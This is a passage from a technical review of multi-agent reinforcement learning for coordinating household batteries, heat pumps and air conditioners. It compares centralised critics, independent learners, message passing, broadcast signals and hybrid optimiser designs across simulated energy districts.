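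That task suits attention unusually well because the weights $w_{ij}$ sum to one, which makes the summary $x_i$ a weighted mean. A district's peak, however, depends on the sum of the loads. Ten homes drawing 3 kW each give the same weighted mean as 100 such homes, so the critic also needs the number of homes or the district load as an input.

A factored critic shrinks the problem differently. In FACMAC, each home has a small critic $Q_i$ over its own observations and action, and a mixing network combines their outputs into one value for the district:

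$$Q_{\text{tot}}=g\big(s,\,Q_1(o_1,a_1),\dots,Q_N(o_N,a_N)\big)$$

Each small critic for the homes above would have 32 inputs and about 6,300 weights, so the total grows in proportion to the number of homes. QMIX's mixing function must never fall when one of the $Q_i$ rises. In FACMAC the actors choose the actions, so this restriction is optional. Without it, FACMAC's critic can represent the contract game and the charging game, which QMIX cannot.

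Peng and colleagues found that FACMAC did better than MADDPG on simulated robots, particle games and StarCraft, and that its lead widened with more agents. A version with an unrestricted mixing network solved some tasks that neither a single large critic nor the restricted version could solve, but the restricted version is easier to learn. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler related method, DOP, whose critic is a weighted sum of the agents' own values. DOP converges to a local optimum under mild assumptions, but FACMAC beat it in every StarCraft scenario that Peng and colleagues tried.

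### Centralised rehearsal for 30 homes

Charbonnier and colleagues adapted FACMAC to the simulated homes that Charbonnier had earlier controlled with Q-tables and marginal rewards, and kept the shared cost. Each home's electric car has a 39 kWh battery that charges at up to 6.6 kW. The weather, prices and carbon intensity come from January 2021.

Each home takes three actions in every time step: how far to charge or discharge the car, how much to heat, and how much of the delayable consumption to run. The simulator scales each action to its feasible range. For the car, it computes that range from the day's remaining trips, so a real controller would need households to announce their trips. In operation, the actor observes only the carbon-adjusted price of grid electricity over the next 24 hours.

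The researchers made three changes to FACMAC. A convolutional layer in the actor picks out patterns in the price series, such as low prices before a peak. Hysteretic learning keeps the critic from undervaluing an action because a neighbour was exploring. These two changes increased the savings for ten homes, mainly by improving the worst runs. The third change, an added penalty for deviating from the decisions of an optimiser with perfect foresight, did not help, although the earlier Q-tables had needed data from such an optimiser to work at scale.

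With 30 homes, the factored critic saved £49.84 per home per month compared with homes that charge immediately and delay nothing. Lower energy bills accounted for £46.51 and lower emissions for £3.56, while extra battery wear and network charges reduced the saving by £0.22. The paper's conclusion gives a slightly lower total, £46.82. It also reports the saving as 7.4% of the cost, but Charbonnier's thesis reported a similar saving in pounds as 18.6%, so the amounts in pounds are easier to compare across her studies.

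The larger gain was in training time. According to trend lines the researchers fitted to their measurements, ten training runs for 30 homes take about seven and a half hours with the Q-tables and about 12 minutes with the factored critic. Training time for the Q-tables grows with the square of the number of homes, because of the method's optimisations and extra simulations, while the factored critic's grows in proportion to the number of homes. Charbonnier and colleagues suggest that the Q-tables still saved more below ten homes because the factored critic must combine many individual critics to work well.

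The study shows that a factored critic makes training practical, but the homes again had little to coordinate, since prices do not respond to demand and the paper leaves network limits to future work. By the paper's description, all 30 homes use the same actor network and observe the same prices, so they all request the same actions and differ only in what their cars and rooms allow. If the reward were for a low district peak, this design would still tend to produce a rebound peak.

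### Information the actors never see

Many centralised critics take the true state as input, because the simulator provides it and it is more compact than a long history of observations. *On Centralized Critics* proves that this can bias the actors' updates. A state-based critic gives each state a single value, averaged over everything the agents might have observed before reaching it, even though the actors' next actions depend on what they observed.

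In the standard example, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can open a door or listen, which carries a small penalty and gives a hint that is right 85% of the time. Suppose they plan to listen twice and then open the likelier door. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, one more round of listening has a clearly positive value, because they will almost certainly open the safe door next. A state-based critic assigns that round a value of $-18.2$, whatever they have heard.

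A building controller may have no sensor for wall temperature, but it could find out how warm the walls are by running the heat pump for an hour and measuring how quickly the air warms up. A critic that receives the wall temperature directly, but not the controller's past observations, assigns no value to the information gained from this test, so the controller is unlikely to learn to run it.

*On Centralized Critics* removes the bias by giving the critic both the state and the observation histories. In theory this makes the actor's updates noisier than any of the alternatives, but in the experiments this critic usually did best because it was easier to train accurately. The bias matters little when the latest observation contains nearly everything useful, as in StarCraft, where distant units rarely affect a soldier's decision and critics that used only the state did well.

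The bias helped in one case, where two agents could push a box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100. Only agents trained with the state-based critic learned to choose the far target. This was luck, since the bias could equally have steered them away from it.

### MAPPO and independent PPO

MAPPO applies these ideas to proximal policy optimisation. All the homes first act with their current policies for a while, and the trainer records what happened. A centralised critic $V(s)$ then estimates the expected return from the district's overall situation. Unlike MADDPG's critic, it does not take the homes' actions as inputs. In its simplest form, the advantage of what happened in an hour is

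$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

and practical versions combine several hours. Each actor makes its chosen action more likely if the advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative, within the limits on the probability ratio. After a few updates the trainer discards the data. Independent PPO (IPPO) is identical except that each home's critic $V_i(o_i)$ uses only that home's observations.

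Suppose the neighbours' batteries happen to be full one evening, so the peak is low and every home's reward is high. If a home's IPPO critic has no data on those batteries, its advantage estimate partly credits the home's own action for the good result. MAPPO's critic has that data, so it predicts a high reward, and subtracting this prediction accounts for the batteries' effect. But if the reward is shared, MAPPO gives all 25 homes the same advantage in a given hour, including a home that took the wrong action. MAPPO therefore does not solve credit assignment, which COMA's baseline is designed to address.

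In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO matched or beat leading centralised methods on several hard StarCraft maps. They suggested that PPO is robust to changes in the other agents' policies because it limits how much each update changes its own policy. In 2022, Chao Yu and colleagues popularised MAPPO with strong results on four sets of games, and IPPO came close to it on many of them. These findings undermined the view that independent learners need a centralised critic. They also fit Lyu and colleagues' theorem, since PPO learns from data generated by the current policies, and the observation that agents in StarCraft can see most of what matters.

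Results from 2025 are less favourable to IPPO. In the robot-navigation tests by Pshenitsyn and colleagues, MAPPO brought about twice as many robots to their goals as IPPO on the open map, and more than two and a half times as many in the maze. IPPO also won no battles on the three-soldier task, where MAPPO won some. MAPPO's results depend heavily on the amount of data. Reddi and colleagues found that it did much worse on the standard StarCraft benchmark, where they trained it for 2 million steps, than on the faster version, where they trained it for 10 million.

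## Coordinating without a centralised critic

A centralised critic is available only during training, so each home still has to choose its action without knowing what its neighbours are about to do. Other designs supply that information while the controllers run. The homes can decide in turn, exchange messages with a few neighbours, or all receive the same measurement of the district. They can also leave the shared objective to an optimiser. All of these need more communication while running than CTDE does.

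### Taking turns: MARLISA

Vazquez-Canteli, Henze and Nagy (2020), in *Marlisa*, had buildings decide one after another. The name stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning with iterative sequential action selection. Each building has its own SAC agent and a regression model that predicts the building's net load from its observations and the action under consideration. Every hour, the buildings go through these steps:

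1. The first building's agent picks a provisional action, and its regression model predicts the resulting net load.
2. The next building receives that prediction as an extra observation, picks its own action and adds its own predicted load.
3. The running total passes down the chain to the last building.
4. The round repeats, so that the buildings at the front can revise their choices in light of the others' total.
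5. After the last round, all the buildings carry out their actions at the same time.

Suppose three homes each have 2 kW of surplus solar power at noon and a battery that can charge at 3 kW. If independent agents have all learned to charge at full power at noon, the district draws 3 kW from the grid. In a chain, home 1 might charge at 3 kW and pass on a net load of 1 kW, and home 2 might do the same and pass on a running total of 2 kW. Home 3 can then leave its battery idle and export its 2 kW, so the district's net load is zero. In the next round, home 1's agent receives the other two homes' combined net export of 1 kW, which matches home 1's draw, so the agent has no reason to change its action.

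The reward mixes the building's own load with the district's. Nweye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world challenges for multi-agent reinforcement learning in grid-interactive buildings*, used the following version, written here so that drawing power counts as positive:

$$r_t^i=-0.01\,\operatorname{sign}(e_t^i)\,(e_t^i)^2\,\max(0,L_t)$$

A home that draws 3 kW receives a reward of −0.54 when the district draws 6 kW and −0.27 when the district draws 3 kW. A home that exports while the district imports receives a positive reward. When the district as a whole exports, every home's reward is zero.

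Turn-taking keeps two homes from choosing the same hour, because the later one can avoid the hour its neighbour has picked. In principle it also solves the coordination problem in the evening contract. Home 2 can learn that full shedding is the right reply to full shedding from the few trials in which home 1 attempts it, whereas when both homes decide at once it learns only an average over everything home 1 does. Credit assignment is easier too, because each building's own load appears in its reward.

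Part of the incentive problem remains because a building's reward omits the penalty its extra load adds to its neighbours' rewards. Training is also still non-stationary, because a running total of 20 kW at noon describes only the present hour, and what it implies for the evening depends on policies that are still changing.

The original tests covered four groups of nine buildings, each group in a different climate. MARLISA did better than independent learners with the same reward, which suggests that the exchange itself helped. Compared with a hand-tuned rule-based controller, it cut the average daily peak by 15% and ramping by 35%, and raised the load factor by 10%. It overtook that controller within a simulated year.

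Later comparisons did not reproduce this advantage. In 2022, Nweye and colleagues simulated nine commercial and apartment buildings in Austin for four years, with three runs per setting. Independent SAC agents, whose reward covered only their own building's consumption, did about as well as MARLISA on all four measures, including the average daily peak and ramping. A rule with charging rates chosen by grid search beat both on peak, load factor and ramping. The researchers concluded that plain SAC was sufficient and that the buildings could avoid the overhead of sharing information.

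In *A scalable demand-side energy management control strategy for large residential districts*, Savino, Minella and colleagues (2025) gave MARLISA and independent SAC the same reward, with three quarters of the weight on the district's load. In Texan districts of 10 to 100 homes, MARLISA cut the average daily peak by 1% to 13.5% relative to a fixed timetable, and independent SAC cut it by 20% to 28.5%. In California, both cut it by about 40%. Unfinished training may explain some of the gap in Texas, because MARLISA's learning rate was less than a third of SAC's and both trained for 10 to 15 passes through the same two months.

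CityLearn's implementation of MARLISA lets the designer set the number of rounds and switch off information sharing. Switching it off while keeping the reward and learning rate fixed would show how much sharing contributes in a given district.

In 2021, Ruben Glatt and colleagues published a version of MARLISA with a centralised critic. The running total covers only the current hour, but a critic that sees every building during training can also consider how full the neighbours' batteries are when it judges whether charging now is worthwhile. According to Nweye and colleagues, this version produced smoother trajectories than the original, which is stronger evidence of reduced ramping than of a lower peak.

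The chain takes time, and one unreachable home can hold up the rest unless the others skip it. In the Texan district of 100 homes, Savino and colleagues measured 0.43 seconds of computing per agent for MARLISA and 0.29 for independent SAC. If all 100 homes compute in sequence, one MARLISA round takes 43 seconds. That hardly matters for hourly decisions, but it is too slow for services that need a response within seconds.

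### Messages between neighbours

Mai and colleagues studied how air conditioners could help a grid operator reduce demand within seconds, as it must when a passing cloud cuts solar output. In their simulation, the combined consumption of the air conditioners in a group of houses had to follow a power target. The target varied randomly around the houses' average power need by up to 90%, in a mix of waves lasting 5 to 80 seconds. Every 4 seconds, each house's agent decided whether its 6 kW air conditioner should be on or off.

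The 40-second lockout after each switch-off makes coordination hard. A greedy controller, which switches on the houses furthest above their target temperature until it reaches the power target, soon has most of its units locked out and none left to switch on. Some houses have to hold their units back, so it helps if each house's controller receives information about which neighbouring units are available.

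Mai and colleagues compared two kinds of message:

- **Fixed messages.** Each house sends its neighbours three numbers: how far its temperature is from the target, how much lockout time remains, and whether the unit is on. Each neighbour's numbers always occupy the same place in the receiving network's input.
- **Learned messages.** Each house's network learns what to send, and the receiving house weights the incoming messages by attention. Some centralised critics use the same calculation, but here it runs in the actors, during operation. The method is called TarMAC, for targeted multi-agent communication.

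All the agents in the table below, except the thermostat and MPC, trained with MAPPO and shared one policy network. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error in watts per house over two simulated days, so lower is better.

| Controller | 10 houses | 50 houses | 250 houses | 1,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that ignores the target | 830 | 426 | 318 | 296 |
| MPC | 344 | – | – | – |
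| MAPPO without messages | 434 | 215 | 132 | 107 |
| MAPPO with fixed messages | 253 | 161 | 127 | 122 |
| MAPPO with learned messages | 247 | 158 | 115 | 101 |

With ten houses, messages cut the error by more than 40%. With 1,000, learned messages were only slightly better than none, and fixed messages were worse than none. Independent errors cancel in a large group, as they did for the hundred homes that chose their charging hour by coin flip, so a good average policy is nearly enough. With fixed messages, the air conditioners switched on one after another in order of their position, in a repeating pattern. Mai and colleagues suspect that this local coordination biases neighbouring houses in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancel.

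The results with faulty links fit the same suspicion. When half of the fixed messages failed, the error with ten houses rose from 253 to 597 watts, but with 1,000 houses it fell from 122 to 115. With learned messages, the error barely changed at any size. But an agent that had trained with nine neighbours did badly when it was permanently limited to communicating with only a few, and needed about seven to perform well. It is unclear why it performs better with random losses, which leave it with four or five messages on average.

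The learned messages worked best with nine neighbours, because messages from more neighbours can dilute the important ones. The best agents had trained in groups of only 10 or 20 houses, even when Mai and colleagues ran them in groups of 1,000. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment, which becomes harder as more houses share the tracking penalty. Messages do not solve that problem, but if a policy works for any number of houses, the designer can avoid it by training in a small group.

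Messages mainly give each house information it cannot observe itself, and they let houses avoid acting at the same moment. They do not change the agents' rewards, so they do not fix any incentive failure. In this study, the agents with messages and those without both trained with a centralised critic that received information about the other houses' states but not their actions. The table therefore shows how much messages add to CTDE, not whether they could replace it.

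The figures are also closer to each design's best performance than to its typical performance. For each learning method, Mai and colleagues trained 16 agents per configuration, picked the two with the best test returns and reported the better score. A designer who trains a single agent can expect a larger error.

### One signal for every home

The air conditioners that did not exchange messages still received the power target and the group's total consumption every 4 seconds, both divided by the number of houses. This is a broadcast signal, a single measurement of the whole system that every agent receives as part of its observation. A meter on the local transformer could supply the total, so homes would not have to communicate with each other.

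A signal of this kind makes an independent learner's rewards more predictable. Suppose every home's reward is minus the squared district load, and let $e^i$ be home $i$'s load and $z$ the combined load of its neighbours. If home $i$ observes $z$, its critic can learn the fixed function $-(e^i+z)^2$, rather than an average that shifts as the neighbours learn.

MADDPG gets the same benefit by giving the critic every home's action. Here one extra number is enough, because homes that interact only through the district load are affected by their neighbours' total load, not by each neighbour's share. The important difference from MADDPG is that the actor also uses this number, so it can respond to the neighbours during operation.

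How $z$ develops over the rest of the day still depends on the neighbours' changing policies, a problem that MADDPG's critic shares. Broadcasting the total energy stored in the district's batteries would reduce it. Meter readings also lag behind the neighbours' current actions. The last reading is a good substitute for the current load if the load changes slowly, but not if all the homes react to that reading at once.

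The reaction can be worse than no signal, because homes can overshoot in operation just as they do when they all learn at once. Let $x_t$ be the amount by which the district load exceeds its target. If each of $N$ homes responds by cutting its load by a fraction $g$ of that excess, then, with everything else constant,

$$x_{t+1}=(1-gN)\,x_t$$

If ten homes each cut a tenth of the excess ($g=0.1$), they remove it in one step. If the same controllers later run in a district of 25 homes, an excess of 4 kW becomes a shortfall of 6 kW, then an excess of 9 kW, and so on until the batteries reach their limits. With $g=0.1$, the swings grow in any district of more than 20 homes.

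Dividing the signal by the number of homes prevents this. If each home sees the excess per home, $x_t/N$, and cuts its load by that amount, the district removes the excess in one step whether it has 10 homes or 1,000. This probably helps explain why the air-conditioner policies still worked in groups a hundred times larger than those they trained in. But the instability returns if the number of homes is wrong, for example if the operator still divides by 10 after the district has grown to 25.

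Equipment that can only switch on or off also needs some variation between units, because identical controllers that receive the same signal will all switch together. In the air-conditioner simulation, the houses differed in temperature and remaining lockout time, so the same signal led to different decisions. In a group of similar, equally charged batteries, a small random delay can provide the variation.

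A price published in advance is also a common signal, but it does not change with the homes' response, so damping cannot prevent the rebound peak. Homes can also herd when they discharge. *MARLEM* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) gives the example of batteries that all discharge when the price peaks, which can overload lines and push voltages outside their limits.

*MARLEM* is a simulator of local energy markets, in which households trade with one another. Salazar-Peña and colleagues built it to study the approach in their other paper, which adds system-wide measures to each agent's observation and reward. They call this implicit cooperation, because the agents exchange no messages and train without a shared critic. The reward scales each agent's own result by how well the whole market is doing and by the agent's contribution to it.

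Seeing that a line is congested helps an agent predict its reward, but a household that earns the same either way has no reason to relieve the congestion. Only the change in the reward gives it one. The factor for the whole market depends on everyone's behaviour, so it brings back some of the credit-assignment problem, which the factor for the agent's own contribution is meant to offset. A broadcast signal does not help two homes that have settled on a worse plan, such as partial shedding in the evening contract, switch to a better one.

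### An optimiser for the batteries, learners for comfort

The remaining design takes the shared objective away from the learners. A central optimiser controls all the batteries with MPC, and a SAC agent in each home controls only the heat pump and aims only to keep its own rooms comfortable. Every hour, the optimiser solves

$$\min_{b}\;\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H-1}\Big(\sum_i\big(\hat e_\tau^i+b_\tau^i\big)-T_\tau\Big)^2$$

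where $\hat e_\tau^i$ is the forecast net load of home $i$ without its battery, $b_\tau^i$ is the battery's charging power, $T_\tau$ is the target for the district and $H$ is the number of hours in the plan. Each battery must stay between empty and full and within its power limit. Each time, the optimiser sends out only the first hour's charging powers.

The division follows from how easy each device is to model. A battery model needs a few figures, such as capacity, maximum power and losses, which come with the product. Each house needs its own thermal model, and Nweye and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of MPC in the sector to the cost of building and calibrating these models. A learner can instead discover how its house behaves by trial and error.

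The optimisation is also much easier for batteries. With 25 homes and a 24-hour plan, the problem has 600 continuous variables and a quadratic objective with a single minimum, which standard software finds quickly. On/off devices with a lockout require a search over combinations of on/off settings. In the air-conditioner study, MPC needed about 93 seconds of computing to control ten houses for 100 seconds, and Mai and colleagues could not run it for 50 houses.

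This arrangement removes most of the multi-agent problem. A single optimiser plans all the batteries together, so they cannot overshoot by reacting to one another, and there is no shared reward to divide among them. A heat-pump agent whose reward depends only on its own rooms and electricity use faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so it can use plain SAC.

The drawback is that the heat pumps no longer help with the district's objective. An agent rewarded only for comfort has no incentive to warm the house before the evening peak. If homes also pay a fixed tariff, their heat pumps can create a rebound peak, which the batteries have to absorb. The homes that Savino and colleagues simulated each had a 13.5 kWh battery with a maximum power of 2.5 kW, so 100 such homes could cut the district load by at most 250 kW, for a little over five hours.

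A designer might try to recover the heat pumps' flexibility by adding the district's tracking error to their rewards, but the batteries would then hide the learners' mistakes. A heat pump that runs at the wrong time would incur no penalty until the batteries are empty and the optimiser can no longer compensate, perhaps hours later. Basing the penalty on the load before the batteries act would keep each heat pump's effect visible. But the heat-pump agents would then share a reward again, which would bring back the problems of credit assignment and changing neighbours.

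Forecasts of the heat pumps' demand link the SAC agents to the optimiser. If the heat pumps draw 4 kW more than forecast, the district misses its target by 4 kW for that hour, and the optimiser can correct only later hours. The forecasts are least reliable while the SAC agents are still learning, because their behaviour changes from week to week. Training the agents first and fitting the forecasts to their final behaviour avoids this problem.

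This design needs more from its communication link than the other three do. Every hour, the optimiser must receive each battery's charge and enough data to forecast each home's load, then send each battery a command. The result may also be unequal. Pinto, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2022) warn in *Enhancing energy management in grid-interactive buildings* that, under centralised control, what is best for the district can raise the costs of individual buildings. Here, a home with a large battery could do most of the charging and discharging and bear most of the wear. If the link fails, each battery needs a local rule to fall back on, and a rule that makes every battery charge at the same hour would bring back the rebound peak.

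## What the comparisons in simulated districts found

Researchers have compared independent learners with more centralised arrangements in several simulated districts, with conflicting results. Centralised training did clearly better in the energy market that Salazar-Peña and colleagues simulated and in most tests by Savino and colleagues. In *STEMS*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that MADDPG did better than independent SAC on cost and equally well on peak. Independent learners did better in the comparisons by Khouja, Jendoubi and colleagues (2026, *Characterizing MARL for Energy Control*), Mohammadi and colleagues, and Pinto and colleagues.

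| Study | Agents | Reward | Seeds | Measure | Independent | More centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salazar-Peña and colleagues | 8 | Own result, scaled by the market's health | 1 | Mean reward (higher is better) | SAC 54.5 | SAC with centralised training 3,158.2 |
| Savino and colleagues | 25 of up to 100 | Three quarters district load, one quarter own cost | Not stated | Cost and daily peak against a timetable | SAC +8.4%, −27.6% | Attention critic −13.6%, −33.1% |
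| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | Own cost and comfort plus a district term | 5 | Cost and daily peak (rules = 1) | SAC 0.824, 0.856 | MADDPG 0.795, 0.854 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 25 | Shared | Not stated | Bias from a flat target | SAC 24.8% | MAPPO 37.8% |
| Khouja and colleagues | 6 | Shared | 3 for tuning | Overall score | IPPO best | MAPPO worse, less stable |
| Pinto and colleagues | 4 | Own cost plus load flattening | 15 for learning curves | Cost and peak against a timetable | SAC −6.9%, −13.8% | One central SAC −3.3%, −9.7% |

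The last row compares independent learners with a single controller for all the buildings, so it is not a test of centralised training.

### A collapse in an energy market

Salazar-Peña and colleagues found the largest gap. Their eight agents include a hospital, a shopping mall, a university campus, a solar farm and two residential blocks, all connected to a standard test network. Every hour, each agent offers to buy or sell electricity at a price it chooses, and trades with the others or with the utility. The researchers trained every combination of three algorithms and three training arrangements for 10,000 simulated days. One of the algorithms, asynchronous PPO, collects data while the networks are updating and corrects for the slight difference between the policy that collected the data and the current one.

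The table shows the mean reward of each combination, with the highest reward in brackets.

| Algorithm | Fully central | Centralised training | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,099.4 (3,123.3) | 3,004.8 (3,074.1) | 2,742.5 (2,935.2) |
| Asynchronous PPO | 3,143.9 (3,272.1) | 3,096.5 (3,181.4) | 2,998.0 (3,243.5) |
| SAC | 3,139.8 (3,189.7) | 3,158.2 (3,166.1) | 54.5 (708.4) |

Without a centralised critic, SAC lost 98% of its mean reward, ordinary PPO lost 9% and asynchronous PPO lost 3%. Independent learning therefore worked tolerably in this market with both versions of PPO but not with SAC.

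Salazar-Peña and colleagues report that independent asynchronous PPO reached 99% of the best fully centralised result. That figure compares the highest rewards, although they describe one of these, 3,243.5, as a converged mean. Comparing the mean rewards gives 95%. The independent version's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 431 against 65 for centralised training.

They attribute SAC's collapse to entropy, arguing that when every agent is rewarded for acting randomly and no shared critic steadies the estimates, the market becomes too chaotic to learn from. None of the nine combinations tests this by changing only the entropy setting, and two other settings could have contributed.

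SAC's replay buffer started with a capacity of 1,000 samples, or about 42 simulated days at one sample an hour, while Mohammadi and colleagues' buffer held a million. A buffer as small as SAC's can contribute to oscillation. However, the centralised versions of SAC did well with the same starting capacity, so the small buffer can be at most part of the cause.

The target entropy also differed: it was minus the number of the agent's own actions for independent agents, and minus the total number of all agents' actions for the centralised arrangements. If the trainer applied the centralised target to each actor separately, the actors had to become almost deterministic. A target of −8 per action corresponds to a uniform choice over less than a thousandth of the action's range, compared with about a fifth for the usual −1. The centralised version would then have avoided the entropy problem because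 of its settings rather than its critic. If the trainer applied the target to the sum of the actors' entropies, the two settings are equivalent.

All nine combinations used a single random seed, but each had ten trials with different learning settings, so one unlucky run probably does not explain a collapse this large. The small differences between the other results are less certain.

Mean reward also doesn't show how large the imbalances on the grid were. SAC with centralised training earned the highest mean reward, but the market's hourly imbalance under it averaged a surplus of 46.5 kWh with a standard deviation of 93.5. Independent asynchronous PPO had an average shortfall of 58 kWh and a standard deviation of only 39.1. The root-mean-square imbalance, which combines average and spread, was about 104 kWh for the centrally trained agents, 70 for the independent ones and 58 for the best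 fully central controller. The independent agents were steadier than the centrally trained ones, but their average market price was more than twice as high, and they used only 9% of their available flexibility in trades between themselves, against 23% under central control.

### Attention critics, MADDPG and a weak baseline

Savino and colleagues compared independent SAC with a SAC-style method whose critic uses attention over all the homes. They trained on two months of data and tested on the next month, in districts of up to 100 homes in Texas and 73 in California. Each home had a controllable battery and hot-water tank. Electricity cost 54 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 9 p.m. and 22 cents otherwise.

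Compared with a fixed timetable, the attention method cut costs by 10% to 18% in Texas and 9% to 12.5% in California, while independent SAC raised costs in every district tested. The results for peak load favoured the attention method less clearly. In California's full district, with three quarters of the reward's weight on the district load, independent SAC cut the average daily peak by 40.0% and the attention method cut it by 39.3%.

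The researchers also varied that weight. When it is zero, a home's reward depends only on its own imports and the fixed tariff, so giving the critic the neighbours' data adds nothing useful. Yet with 100 Texan homes, the attention method still cut costs by 13.3%, while independent SAC raised them by 9.8%.

Savino and colleagues think this suggests that awareness of other homes helps even selfish agents, because the homes share a grid. But the shared grid does not affect a selfish home's reward in CityLearn, so something else must have made the difference. The attention method chooses each action from fixed levels, spaced a tenth of the battery's capacity apart, while SAC chooses from a continuous range. The attention method also subtracts a baseline like COMA's.

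Independent SAC may have learned badly. Each home with a selfish reward faced a single-agent problem, yet SAC still did worse than a timetable that ignores the price. Training covered roughly 15,000 to 22,000 simulated hours. The reward was also small outside the evening. It multiplies the cube of the price by the cube of the home's imports, so the penalty for importing 1 kWh is 0.16 in the evening but only 0.01 at other times, and an entropy bonus could easily outweigh the smaller penalty.

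Zhang and colleagues provide a more neutral test of MADDPG because it was one of their baselines, not their proposed method. They simulated a year in five homes, two commercial buildings and one mixed-use building in Texas, and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Measure | Independent SAC | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.824 | 0.795 |
| Average daily peak | 0.856 | 0.854 |
| Electricity use | 0.813 | 0.856 |
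| Ramping | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| Share of occupied hours with discomfort | 48.5% | 35.7% |

The first four rows are relative to a rule-based controller. MADDPG cost 3.5% less than independent SAC although its buildings used 5% more electricity, so its average cost per kilowatt-hour was about 8% lower, evidently because it was better at moving load to low-price hours. It also kept rooms more comfortable, but both learners let rooms drift more than 2°C from the setting far more often than the rule-based controller did (13% of occupied hours). Part of their savings came from heating and cooling less. The researchers give no spread across the five seeds, so it is hard to tell whether the 3.5% cost difference would hold with five other seeds.

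The near-tie on peaks may be due to the reward rather than the algorithms. The district term in the reward is, as printed, proportional to $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the district's imports as a share of the grid limit. Two hours at 20% and 80% of the limit give $0.64+0.04=0.68$, but two hours at 50% give only $0.25+0.25=0.50$, so the term favours an uneven load over a flat one with the same total. No critic could have used this term to teach the buildings to flatten the district's load, although other parts of the reward still favoured smoother use by each building.

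### Districts where independent learners did better

Khouja and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of training methods. They used the six homes from the CityLearn Challenge 2023, each with a battery, a hot-water tank and a cooling device. They compared independent PPO, independent SAC and MAPPO, each with and without a memory of past hours, and tuned every algorithm separately by trying 21 settings with three seeds each.

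Independent PPO had the best overall score, both on average and in the worst cases. MAPPO's results varied much more from seed to seed, which Khouja and colleagues attribute to its centralised critic, which takes the joined observations of all the homes as input. MAPPO still had good runs and sometimes achieved the lowest carbon emissions. Memory helped the independent learners with ramping and led them to discharge their batteries less deeply, but it did not consistently improve comfort, which depends on quick reactions.

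The differences were small, with average scores for all six versions between roughly 0.62 and 0.66, where lower is better. The researchers trained and tested on the same three months, so the scores measure how well each method learned those weeks, not which controller would cope best with a new summer.

Pinto and colleagues compared one SAC controller for a restaurant and three apartment buildings with a separate SAC controller for each. Both arrangements received the district's total load and managed tanks of chilled and hot water. The separate controllers reduced costs and peaks more, as the main table shows. They cut the average daily peak by 11%, while the central controller raised it by 2%. Under central control, costs in two of the apartment buildings were 3% to 4% higher than under the timetable, although the district as a whole saved money.

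This result is surprising in theory, since a central controller can imitate any set of separate ones. But the central controller had to learn eight actions at once from five simulated summers, about 11,000 hours, while each separate controller had to learn only two from the same data. The variation between the central controller's training runs grew as training went on, while the variation between the separate controllers' runs stayed stable. The fully central SAC in Salazar-Peña and colleagues' market did well after up to 240,000 hours of training.

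The two arrangements also had different rewards. The central controller's penalty squared the district's total load, while the separate controllers' penalty summed the squares of the buildings' loads, which leaves out the term that couples the buildings. Flattening each building's load was apparently enough to flatten the total in this district.

### Tracking a flat load

Mohammadi and colleagues set a harder task, in which a district of 25 homes in Vermont had to hold its load constant through the winter. They trained on January and tested on February, comparing independent SAC, MAPPO, MPC and the hybrid in which an optimiser runs the batteries and SAC agents run the heat pumps.

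Because the target is constant, the squared root-mean-square tracking error equals the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation of the load, with all three measured as percentages of the target. The fourth column of the table below can therefore be calculated from the second and third.

| Controller | Bias | Root-mean-square error | Variation of the load | Hours outside comfort band | Degree-hours of discomfort |
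|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 42.3% | 74.6% | 61% | 14.1% | 27 |
| MPC | 8.8% | 56.7% | 56% | 24.8% | 106 |
| Independent SAC | 24.8% | 61.5% | 56% | 17.5% | 47 |
| MAPPO | 37.8% | 71.7% | 61% | 19.2% | 126 |
| Hybrid | 4.8% | 57.1% | 57% | 16.8% | 103 |

The hybrid had by far the lowest bias, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that it best balanced tracking and comfort. But its load varied as much from hour to hour as independent SAC's did, and the two controllers differed mainly in how much electricity the district used on average.

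Batteries hardly change the average load, so a lower monthly average must come mostly from the heat pumps. The researchers report that one home overheated for a long time under independent SAC, which would raise the average. Homes under the hybrid left the comfort band about as often as those under independent SAC, but their discomfort in degree-hours was more than twice as high. The bias of 4.8% is therefore weak evidence that central control of the batteries improved the shape of the load.

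MPC achieved a flatter load in January, the month the researchers had used to fit its models, reducing the variation to 39%. In February the models fitted less well and the variation rose to 56%, even though MPC had perfect forecasts of the weather and the baseline load.

The result is clearer between the two pure learning methods. Independent SAC beat MAPPO on both tracking errors and both comfort measures, though MAPPO shared the effort more evenly among the homes, about as evenly as the hybrid. The main text doesn't give the number of seeds, which matters particularly for MAPPO because its results varied so much in Khouja and colleagues' benchmark.

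Results from the CityLearn Challenge give some support to combining planning with learning. According to Khouja and colleagues, a single central SAC controller took second place in 2020, and a Virginia Tech team won in 2021 with a simplified MPC problem that used cost weights tuned by evolutionary search.

Accounts of the 2022 competition conflict. Mohammadi and colleagues write that all the top solutions among more than 600 participants were hybrids and that pure reinforcement learning did worse. Khouja and colleagues write that the winners used MAPPO and that the fourth-placed team combined handwritten rules with multi-agent learning. Both could be right if the winners added rules or a planner to MAPPO, but neither account describes the winning entry in enough detail to tell. Either way, the competition is poor evidence about training, because the teams also differed in forecasts, rewards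 and engineering effort.

### How tightly the task couples the homes

A centralised critic can help only if the homes affect one another's returns, so weak coupling between homes is an obvious possible reason why it sometimes does not help.

Khouja and colleagues measured each agent's importance by comparing the team's reward with and without that agent's action. The scores were mostly within 0.05 of zero, against an average team reward of −0.78. They conclude that the agents work largely independently, even those trained with a centralised critic, and that none of them is lazy.

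The first conclusion is plausible, and the form of the reward supports it. The reward adds up discomfort, electricity use, ramping and the use of solar power. Total electricity use is a sum over the homes, and discomfort is separate for each home, so only the ramping and solar terms could make one home's best action depend on another's. The second conclusion does not follow from the scores, because all the agents could be lazy if no agent's action matters much. A comparison within a single hour would also miss most of a battery's value, which comes when it discharges later.

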